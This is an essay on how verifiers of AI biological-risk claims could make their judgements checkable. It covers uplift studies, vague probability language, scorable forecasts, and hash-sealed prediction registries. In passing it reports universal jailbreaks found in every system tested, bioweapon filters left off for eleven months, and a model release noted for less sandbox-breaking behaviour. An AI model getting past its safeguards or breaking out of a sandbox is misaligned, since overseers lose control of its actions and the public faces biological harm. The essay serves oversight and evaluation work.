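# Scoring the claims of AI biological-risk verifiers and building their track records

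## What verifiers of AI biological risk claim and why outsiders cannot check it

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish only some of the results, because an exact account of where a model helped, and with what, would also be useful to an attacker. Some companies therefore let a *verifier* read the withheld results or run its own tests on the model. A verifier is a body outside the developer that examines evidence on a model's biological risk and publicly reports a judgement on it. An *attestation* is a verifier's public statement of what it concludes from evidence it has seen but does not publish.

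Some secrecy is hard to avoid. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the knowledge needed to make a bioweapon is also needed to make an antidote or a vaccine. A company that hopes its models will speed up drug discovery can hardly remove biology from them, so it has to find out how much of this knowledge users could get from them, and which users could get it.

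Attestations tend to be short. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI staff looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's refusals across a range of harmful requests, and found them "in every system we tested". They also report that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time to find on one model as on another released six months earlier. In the same report, AISI claims, based on its internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", a sentence quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. (A wet lab is one where people handle cells and chemicals.) That sentence alone doesn't give the number of novices, the tasks or the success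 rate.

Developers make similar statements about their own models. Verifiers are there to check these statements, so they should be kept separate from the verifiers' attestations. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help people with basic science backgrounds develop biological weapons. More recently, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, falls below a higher threshold called CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design a novel chemical or biological weapon.

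Outsiders without privileged access also comment. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used only public evidence on Mythos 5.1, so anyone can redo its analysis. It agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2. Its main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk for that model, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to examine for other dangers. In this case at least, the company decides whether a verifier can examine the model.

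### Who does this work, and what they see

AISI has roughly 100 employees, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It tests leading systems before and after release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes a close working relationship in which AI companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

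Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release of May 2026, describes CAISI's access to models unusually clearly. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remain unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The release reports no findings about any model.

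SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does a wider range of work than any of the other verifiers. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe pre-release model assessments, contracts with CAISI and for the EU's AI Office, and several private test sets. SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading developers and has supplied them with lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data. An online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, headed *SecureBio*, names it as co-developer of several of the automated tests Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

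SecureBio also reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company argues how dangerous its models are and why. In a notice carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio called its review "the first of its kind". The LessWrong post on Mythos 5.1 treats this arrangement as the minimum for every major release. The assessor gets all the non-public data behind the company's determination, asks follow-up questions, and publishes a conclusion. SecureBio sells tests to companies whose models it judges. This does not make its judgements wrong, and it may be why SecureBio understands the results so well.

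RAND, an American think-tank, fits the definition more loosely. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and struggle to write down, and that this may create a false sense of security. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. A sceptic can look up that history and dispute the comparison, so the paper is more an argument than an attestation. RAND and SecureBio also analysed transcripts of novices using LLMs in a laboratory trial. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Recent stories*.

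Reading a developer's file gives a verifier a different kind of access from testing the model, and the file can omit problems the developer has not found. Some time after the February report, Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological-weapons content had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. Even a reviewer with a complete copy of the February file could not have learned of this gap from it, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* puts the traffic at about 133 million exchanges from some 50,000 contractors. Anthropic had another model search the exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and that all but 62 of these came from the company's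 own teams or from deliberate attempts to probe the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind had become more likely, and raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

### Uplift

Most of these statements are about *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Readers easily overlook this essential comparison because the most quotable results are about what a model knows.

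The Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's best-known benchmark, shows the difference between how well a model scores alone and how well novices score with its help. The test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models, answering alone, scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who took the test with an LLM's help scored 28%, slightly above the experts but only about half the models' own scores. Measuring uplift would also require the score of similar novices who had only the internet.

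If 4 in 100 people complete a task with the internet and 8 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift can be reported as a doubling or as four percentage points. Both are correct but leave very different impressions, and a verifier that reports "meaningful uplift" gives neither figure.

In its sentence about novices in the wet lab, AISI says only that people with an LLM can succeed, and doesn't say how people without one did. Two months later the non-profit Active Site published a randomised trial of 153 novices that found no significant uplift. The two statements may be compatible. Perhaps AISI's tasks were easier, or its novices would have managed with a search engine. Someone who cannot see AISI's studies cannot tell whether the two statements conflict.

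The news that a model "did not cross the threshold" can sound much more comforting than it is, because CB-2 concerns expert teams and novel weapons. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons.

### Why a reader can check neither the evidence nor the reasoning

The evidence is missing for several reasons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a notice that the unredacted version contains proprietary company information, information that could enable threat actors, and preliminary analyses that may change. Only the risk of enabling threat actors is a public safety reason for withholding material. A reader cannot tell which reason applies to a given redaction.

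Outsiders mostly cannot repeat the tests either. The public can query the released model with its safeguards on, whereas CAISI often tests a version with them off. Some test sets are also kept private because a developer could train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then mean little.

Even if a reader had the results, the verdict would still depend on experts' judgement of them. The LessWrong post found that Anthropic's CB-2 determination relies mainly on specialists who tried to get dangerous help from the model and then graded its answers. There may have been fewer than ten of them, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The post could criticise the published set-up of one automated test, estimating that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model may have been capable of more than it showed. But it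 could not check whether the specialists graded well. The verifiers do not regard the step from results to verdict as settled either. Mueller and Donoughe call it "an open question" how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk.

Verifiers could show more of their reasoning than they usually do. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do unaided, had access to non-public material when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report, on the danger that models automate research and development. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* restates the company's argument, gives METR's assessment and describes in an appendix how the review went. Anthropic had called the risk very low, but METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Readers can follow much of METR's reasoning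 but still have to take its word for the non-public part. METR's verdict is also only about the quality of Anthropic's argument, so the risk might still be very low.

Events have not settled such questions either. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has yet taken place and that informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

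### Past accuracy in place of inspection

Even when the evidence behind an attestation has to stay secret, the verifier's past accuracy could be made public. Similarly, a patient cannot check a radiologist's reading of a scan, but the hospital can count how often later biopsies confirmed her readings. Suppose a body that has read a developer's withheld results writes down a prediction for an upcoming trial of novices. Once the trial's results are published, anyone can compare them with the prediction without seeing the secret material. Enough such comparisons make a *track record*, the complete list of a verifier's registered predictions with their outcomes and scores. The list has to be complete because a verifier free to choose which predictions to show could look accurate by luck alone.

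Judging verifiers by their track records assumes that skill on claims outsiders can check carries over to claims they cannot. There is some reason to believe this, since the same staff write both kinds of claim and interpret results with the same habits. A verifier that reads too much into a benchmark score will probably do so whether or not a later trial could show the mistake. But checkable claims will mostly concern test scores and volunteers in laboratories, while the claims people care about most concern someone who intends harm, and nobody has had practice getting those right. Verifiers may also take more care over predictions they know others will score.

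The assumption therefore seems fairly safe when the cases are similar, such as a published and an unpublished trial of novices, but very shaky when it is extended to the yearly chance of an attack. If a verifier is badly wrong about ordinary trials, that is good reason to doubt its reading of secret ones, but a good record on ordinary trials does not settle whether that reading can be trusted.

Few current public statements about AI and biology can be scored. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that a team from Stanford, MIT and other institutions concluded in December 2024 that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". By April 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its own "high risk" level. That warning doesn't settle whether the team was wrong, because the team had written about the models of its day and attached no date to "immediate". Jason Hausenloy of the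 Center for AI Safety, which develops tests in virology among other fields, came closer to a claim that could be scored when he told The Irish Times that "we're anticipating a Mythos moment for AI and Bio" in the next year, referring to the Anthropic model that had caused alarm over hacking. His prediction has a deadline but no number, so two people could disagree in a year's time about whether the moment had come.

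A probability forecast assigns a figure between 0 and 100% to a statement about something not yet known, such as a 70% chance that a named trial will report a significant benefit from AI by the end of next year. Scoring it requires an event described so clearly that strangers would agree on whether it happened, a deadline, a named source for the answer, and proof that the forecaster gave the figure before the answer came out. A formula can then turn the figure and the outcome into a penalty, which is small for a confident forecast that came true and large for a confident one that failed.

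A single forecast shows very little about a forecaster's skill. Events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, so one miss doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. Over a hundred forecasts at 70%, about seventy should come true, and if only forty-five do, the forecaster was overconfident. To show skill, the forecasts must also be more accurate than those of someone with no special knowledge. Anyone can put 99% on there being no AI-assisted biological attack next week and be right week after week without reading any evidence.

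## Writing a claim as a prediction that can be checked

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes forecasts of Active Site's 2025 wet-lab trial of novices. While the trial was still running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the result. The institute asked 77 forecasters what percentage of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks, both in the group with only the internet and in the group that also had LLMs. Once the results came out, anyone could compare the forecasts with them. If a verifier had claimed only that the models of the day gave "limited help to novices", those results could not have shown whether the claim was right.

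To make such a sentence checkable, a verifier has to supply nine parts. The first five are the model or class of models, whether the safeguards are on, a description of the user, an outcome that someone will measure, and a threshold or range for that outcome. The other four are a closing date, a probability, a *resolution source* (the study, report or body whose finding settles the prediction), and the condition that would make the prediction *void*, and so not scored.

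### What goes wrong when a part is missing

A prediction usually works better if it names a class of models, such as the leading models on general sale in 2026, and gives a rule for deciding which ones count. Models change faster than trials can test them. Anthropic published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and had released a successor ten weeks later, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The laboratory part of the 2025 trial alone took eight weeks. A verifier that writes only "current models" can disown an awkward result by replying that the trial used different ones. If it names only one model, there may never be a trial of that model.

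The safeguards matter as much as the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a statement about what "the model" does for novices could be true of one and false of the other. Safeguards also vary between versions of Fable. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, although the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. When Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Sometimes the developer is wrong about whether the safeguards are on, as Anthropic was during the eleven months of unfiltered contractor chats reported by The Next Web.

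If the verifier doesn't describe the user, it can attribute a failed prediction to the choice of participants. "Novice" could mean someone who left school at sixteen or someone with a biology degree, who might benefit very differently from the same answers. "Help" is just as vague, because a trial can record correct answers, finished steps, hours saved and finished products, and at least one of these measures will probably show some help. Active Site's forecasters could not pick a favorable measure afterwards, because they had to predict completion of all three core tasks within the allotted time.

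Even when they agree on a measure, a verifier and a critic can describe the same result differently, one as "limited" and the other as a doubling. Writing down the predicted range of results beforehand settles the argument. The prediction also needs a closing date. A claim that models will help novices "soon" can never fail, because whoever made it can always ask for more time.

Without a resolution source, each side will cite the study that suits it. The results of AISI's internal studies and Active Site's trial already seem to conflict on novices. The void condition covers the case where nobody does the study. Suppose a verifier predicts that no trial will find significant uplift by the end of 2027, and nobody runs one. The prediction is then literally true, but the verifier has shown no skill. The condition has to be narrow, though. "Unless developers change their safeguards" would void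 almost any prediction in this field, since developers change them every few months.

### Why "likely" cannot be scored

That leaves the probability, which experts often prefer to put into words. Sherman Kent, who came to lead the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that in March 1951 the office called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the Board members who had agreed the wording what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ran from 20–80 to 80–20.

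No attack came, so a Board member who meant 20% had made a fairly good forecast, and one who meant 80% had made a bad one. Nobody can score the sentence they all approved, because it contained no number.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then tried to assign odds to words. They began with eleven phrases but cut the list to five because their evidence didn't support such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" about 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin either way. They reserved "possible" for important matters on which they could give no odds, and banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. Some colleagues laughed at the table and others opposed it. Kent called his opponents "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers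 would miss an exact meaning however hard the writer tried to convey it.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which people broadly agreed on what "probable" and some equivalents meant but disagreed widely about the rest. When researchers later asked much larger groups similar questions, most people's figures for "a real possibility" ranged from about 20% to 80%, the same spread Kent had found on his own Board.

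The problem persisted after the 1950s. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one of those that contained unexplained statements of confidence. Two years later, Congress required a check on whether the intelligence agencies' products expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, now sets an official scale in its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The scale has seven bands: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%).

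ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a level of confidence and a likelihood in the same sentence. Confidence refers to how good the basis for a judgement is, and likelihood refers to how probable the event is. Someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Verifiers could copy this rule, because "we are fairly confident that the model gives little help" leaves a reader unsure which one the verifier means. The directive also tells analysts to address three of the nine parts (the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome), partly so that others can later assess their accuracy.

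Analysts don't necessarily use the ICD 203 scale. One who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used it, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. Even a verifier that follows the scale exactly would be hard to score. ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, so if a verifier calls twenty outcomes "likely", between eleven and sixteen of them should come true. A forecaster who always meant 55% and one who always meant 80% would have written identical reports. A verifier can keep the word for readers who prefer words, provided it prints a number beside it. *ICs Struggle to Express* recounts that the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its major product lines in January 1976.

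### Three developers' claims

The three statements below are developers' claims, not attestations. They are clearer than most public statements in the field, but nobody could score any of them as written.

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee about a six-month study of how language models might contribute to the misuse of biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that models at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces if developers and governments did not put appropriate guardrails in place.

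The testimony gives a time horizon, and the longer end of it passed in July 2026. It mostly lacks the other parts of a checkable prediction. "Substantial risk" could mean 15% or 60%. The meaning of "all the missing pieces" depends on the study's list of steps, which Amodei described only at "a very coarse level of detail". Someone with that list could still work through it with a 2026 model and report how many steps remain. An outsider has to pick a substitute, and the answer depends on which one they pick. Anthropic's later finding that its models can help people with basic training make known weapons supports the warning, while the null result of the 2025 trial counts somewhat against it.

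The condition about guardrails is harder to interpret. Anthropic and other developers did add safeguards, which could void the forecast. But Amodei may have been describing what the systems could do with the safeguards off, in which case the forecast stands. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes the spoken version, which leaves out the condition, so someone scoring that sentence would have no reason to void it.

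OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, published in February 2025, came closer to a checkable claim. A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model, and this one covers a tool that browses the web and writes reports. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected its models to cross that line, its own "High" risk threshold, "in the near future". This prediction specifies the class of models, the kind of user, the kind of threat and a threshold. OpenAI had also tested the tool with and without its safety training. But the prediction doesn't include a specific date or a probability.

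Whether OpenAI's February prediction came true depends on the source used to resolve it. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card said the company would treat its new model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *GPT-5* system card repeated this wording for the next month's model. The prediction came true within five months if it was about OpenAI applying the High rating, but the system cards don't settle whether a model would demonstrably help novices. Forecasting sites asked their users about the rating, with a deadline at the end of 2025. That question is easy to settle, but its answer only shows what OpenAI decided. OpenAI could have tied its expectation to something it did not decide itself, such as a published trial. It was planning laboratory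 studies of novices on harmless stand-in tasks, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

Anthropic's threshold findings of September 2026 are more exact about the model. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names the exact model and notes whether each test used the version with the stricter safeguards. Anthropic judges that the model has reached CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic holds its judgement "with some uncertainty" and gives no figure. The finding has no closing date, because it is about the present, and there is no outside study that would settle it.

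In Anthropic's rules for dangerous capabilities, the CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, version 3.3 instead requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a finding of "CB-2 not reached" still needs a version number beside it, or a later reader may check it against a different test. CB-1 also has more than one wording. The fuller definition in *CB Threat Models* requires significant help both to create or obtain a weapon and to deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage, while the system card's summary mentions only synthesis.

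Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic instead wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. OpenAI had also used "treat" for its High ratings. Treating a model as dangerous is a precaution, and a company can sensibly take it whether the chance that the model is dangerous is 20% or 90%. A scorer who read these decisions as confident forecasts would penalize developers for being careful. Verifiers should therefore separate their recommendations from their forecasts and give probabilities only for the forecasts.

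Someone could turn the September findings into a forecast of whether Anthropic will reverse the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 by a given date. That forecast would be easy to settle, but it would measure how often the company changes its mind. A far better test of the claim, if somebody is willing to run it, would be whether specialists using the model with its safeguards off could match a rare expert on a harmless design problem.

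### One sentence turned into four predictions

In this invented example, a verifier reads a developer's withheld test results in late 2026 and concludes that current models give "limited help to novices". It then commits to four predictions, each closing on 31 December 2027.

| | What the verifier predicts | Figure | Resolution source | Void if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | In a repeat of the 2025 wet-lab trial with 2026 models, the share of the AI group that completes all three core tasks | 80% range of 6–25% | The trial's published report | No such trial reports by the closing date |
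| P2 | The same trial finds a statistically significant difference in favour of the AI group on that measure | 30% | The trial's published report | No such trial reports by the closing date |
| P3 | A developer reports banning an account over biological work that could support weapons | 80% | The developer's published report | Never |
| P4 | A government publicly attributes an attempted biological attack to AI help | 3% | The government's public statement | Never |

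An 80% range is one that the verifier thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result. P1 also needs a definition of "repeat". The verifier can borrow the one the Forecasting Research Institute gave its forecasters for a 2026 trial, which assumed the same design, tasks and sample size with newer models. The safeguards have to match too, since Active Site used some models with their biological safeguards removed. About 77 people had LLMs in the 2025 trial. In a repeat of that size, four finishers would be 5.2% and five would be 6.5%, so one person could determine whether the result reaches the low end of P1's range.

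The range also gives readers a specific claim to dispute. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median forecast of 7% for the AI group in a 2026 repeat. P1's range extends much higher, so this verifier must think that newer models will help novices more than those forecasters expect. Another verifier might also have written "limited help to novices" but meant 3–9%.

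Without the phrase "in favour of the AI group", P2 would also come true if the people with AI did significantly worse. The probability given to P2 also has to fit with P1. If the internet group again finishes at about 7% in a trial of the same size, then by a rough calculation the AI group would need about 18–20% for the difference to pass the usual significance test. That lies in the upper part of P1's range, so 30% is a reasonable probability for P2. A verifier that gave P2 80% without changing P1 would be making nearly contradictory predictions.

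P3 should cover only accounts that a developer first reports after the date of the prediction. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". If that announcement counted, P3 would have come true before the verifier wrote it. The verifier must also decide whether "blocked" means the same as "banned", because a developer might cut off one conversation and leave the account open.

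P4 needs definitions of "attempted" and "AI help". Without them, it's unclear whether P4 covers a plot that police stop at the planning stage, or an attacker who used a chatbot only to translate a web page. The verifier could require an official statement that the attacker had begun preparations and had used an AI system for technical advice. P4 is never void. If every government stays silent until the end of 2027, it resolves as "no", even if an attempt took place and remains classified. P4 is therefore a prediction about whether a government will publicly report such an attempt, and the verifier shouldn't later present a "no" as proof that nobody tried.

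If publishing a figure would reveal something about the withheld results, a verifier can fix and date the prediction now but keep its text secret.

### The objection that a capability is not a forecast

A verifier might object that its claim describes what a model can do today and isn't a forecast. An engineer can likewise certify that a bridge can carry forty tonnes without predicting that a forty-tonne lorry will ever cross it.

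But she is committed to the view that if one does, the bridge will hold. In the same way, a verifier that says a model gives novices limited help should expect certain results if somebody gives the model to novices and measures what they do. If completion rates of 5% and 60% would surprise it equally little, the reader learns very little from its statement. P1 records this expectation and is void if nobody runs the test.

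Some predictions test the original claim better than others. One way to compare them is to ask what a verifier with the opposite view would have written. Someone who believed that the models gave novices great help might put P1 at 20–60% and P2 at 75%, so a trial would separate the two verifiers quite well. The same person might put P3 at 85% and P4 at 5%. Bans depend on how closely developers watch their users and what they choose to publish, and attacks depend mostly on whether anyone wants to carry one out. P3 and P4 are worth making because readers care about misuse, but they are weak tests of whether "limited help" was right.

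Even P1 and P2 don't capture the whole of the original claim. The 2025 trial gave its participants all the laboratory materials and eight weeks, and a real attacker would not have the same supplies or deadline. The tasks are safe enough for volunteers, but the withheld evidence may be about steps that no responsible researcher would let a novice try. The outcome also depends on things the verifier never examined, such as how hard the participants work and how good the other 2026 models are. A verifier could understand the developer's results perfectly and still predict wrongly because half the volunteers lost interest.

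The verifier should therefore print the unscored part of its claim next to the predictions. In the invented case, it might write that P1 and P2 cover three laboratory tasks with 2026-generation models, that it also expects little help with planning and obtaining materials, and that it knows of no upcoming study that could test that expectation. Kent's rule for "possible" suits such statements. The verifier can tell readers that something matters but that it cannot give odds, and nobody should later count the statement as a success or a failure.

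## Registering predictions, including those that must stay secret

The invented verifier's four predictions are worth scoring only if it fixed them before the results came out. Someone else therefore has to hold a dated copy that the verifier cannot change.

A registration date doesn't show what the verifier knew, because verifiers often see evidence before the public does. A verifier that has seen half of a trial's data is partly reporting the result when it "predicts" it. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, describes the same trick among researchers, who finish an experiment, register it as if they were about to begin, and then report that their prediction was confirmed. According to Yamada, journals have no way of detecting this. Registering before a trial enrols anyone is safest, because there are no data yet. A verifier that registers later should at least list the data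 it has had access to.

The log also has to be complete. Suppose a verifier answers twenty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. It will get about ten right, and if it publishes only those ten, its record will look perfect. Yamada calls the research version "overissuing", where a laboratory registers many nearly identical experiments and reports only the ones that worked. Reviewers can't detect this unless they know how many experiments the laboratory registered.

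### What happened when medicine tried this

ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition for considering a paper. Each entry states the trial's *primary endpoint*, the main measure the researchers chose in advance, along with any secondary endpoints. The aim is to prevent *outcome switching*, in which researchers report different measures from those they registered without saying so. Researchers who measure a dozen things and choose which to emphasize afterwards will usually find a favorable result.

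In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested how well this works. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared each published report with the measures promised in the protocol or registry entry before the trial began. A change counted as correct reporting if the trial's researchers had openly declared it.

Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that needed correcting. The trials correctly reported 76% of their promised primary endpoints and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 measures without identifying them as new, more than five per trial. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that prohibit this. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American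 Medical Association* rejected every letter they received.

Six weeks of five journals is a small sample, but a larger review found similar results. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 89 articles and estimated that 29–37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary endpoint and 50–75% in a secondary one. Many of those articles didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so some of these discrepancies may be innocent. The changes can also make results look better. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a study of stroke trials that linked negative findings to omitted measures and positive findings to added ones.

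So registration didn't stop outcome switching, but it let outsiders count it. Counting took one to seven hours per trial because the planned outcomes were in one document and the reported results in another. A registry of predictions could avoid most of this work by printing the outcome and score beside the original wording. A verifier that revises a prediction should be free to add a new dated entry, as long as the old one stays and is still scored.

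### Sealing a prediction with a hash

Some predictions can't go into a public registry as written. A verifier that has read a developer's withheld results may expect one model to be unusually helpful with a particular step, which would be useful information for an attacker. Sometimes the probability alone reveals too much. If every outside forecaster says 10% and the verifier says 90%, readers can guess what the withheld results look like.

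The verifier can instead make a *sealed prediction*, which it fixes and dates now but keeps secret until it can show or score the text. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody has a practical way to work back from the hash to the text, or to find two texts that share a hash. The procedure goes like this:

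1. The verifier writes the full prediction in a plain text file.
2. It adds a long string of random characters to the file.
3. It runs the file through a standard function such as SHA-256, which gives a hash of 64 characters.
4. The registry publishes the hash with a number and the date, while the verifier keeps the file secret.
5. When the time comes, the verifier publishes the file, including the random string.
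6. Anyone can run the file through the same function and compare the result with the published hash.

If the two match, the verifier had written exactly that text by the registration date.

Without the random string, outsiders can often discover a sealed prediction by guessing. Suppose they know that the verifier has sealed its percentage for P2, the prediction that a repeat trial will find a significant benefit from AI, and that entries follow a standard wording. There are only about a hundred whole percentages, so they can write out every version of the entry, hash them all in well under a second, and see which one matches the seal.

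Bricman (2023) ran into this problem in *Hashmarks*, which proposes publishing test questions on dangerous subjects with hashed answers, so that developers can check their models without the answers becoming public. The scheme can't protect the answer to a yes-or-no question, because an attacker can hash both words. One of his defences is a deliberately slow hash function, set to take about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, trying a million candidate answers would take nearly two years, but trying a hundred percentages would take less than two hours.

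A verifier can add a secret random string to each prediction, which Bricman can't do because his users have to be able to test their own answers. A random string of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Each prediction needs a fresh string, because otherwise revealing the string for one would make the others easy to guess.

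The choice of hash function matters too, because a weak one lets a forecaster prepare several predictions with the same hash and later reveal whichever came true. *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2007) demonstrated this by publishing a single MD5 hash that matched twelve PDFs, each naming a different winner. Cryptographers had broken MD5 three years earlier, and Stevens and colleagues wanted people to stop using it. Nobody has publicly shown two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Using plain text is a further precaution, since the PDFs' hashes matched only because of extra data stored in hidden images.

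### Ten sealed predictions, one opened

A verifier can also cheat when the hash function is secure. Suppose that before a trial of novices, it seals ten predictions, each giving a 90% probability that the share of the AI group finishing the tasks will fall in a different range. The first range is under 10%, the second is 10% to just under 20%, and so on up to 100%. The ten hashes look unrelated. If 14% finish, the verifier opens the second prediction and doesn't mention the others. The hash matches and the date is genuine, so a reader who knows of only that prediction will be impressed.

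The remedy for selective opening, where a verifier reveals only the predictions that came true, is a public numbered index. Each hash a verifier registers permanently takes the next number on its list and is given an opening date when it is registered. Suppose a verifier registers ten predictions at 90% confidence and opens only number 2. Readers can see that numbers 1 and 3 to 10 are still unopened, and once their opening date arrives, readers can see that all nine failed.

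The verifier must open every entry on time or account for it. It can account for an entry by showing that the prediction is void, which requires publishing the text and the unmet condition. If it says it has lost the file, the registry should score the entry as though the verifier had been certain and wrong. This is harsh on an honest verifier that keeps bad records, but otherwise losing the file would be the easiest way to hide a mistake. The verifier should also get no credit for predictions outside the index, or it could keep a second list under an employee's name.

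Neglect may be a bigger problem than cheating. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* followed 169 studies registered on the OSF, a site where researchers deposit their plans. After at least four years, the researchers had publicly shared 104 of them (61.5%). When asked about the others, they most often cited practical reasons such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and rejections by reviewers. But the OSF opens every registration after a four-year embargo, whatever the researcher does, so many more studies become known.

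Automatic opening is harder when the text is dangerous, because someone other than the verifier must hold a readable copy. *sealed predictions a solution* describes a working website that seals predictions with a hash and a random string, forbids deletion and publishes each text on its chosen date. George, who runs the site under a pseudonym, says he could decrypt the predictions early. The site also sends each text to an OpenAI moderation service before sealing it. That may be fine for most predictions, but a verifier could hardly submit a finding about biological weapons this way.

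### Predictions that nobody can ever publish

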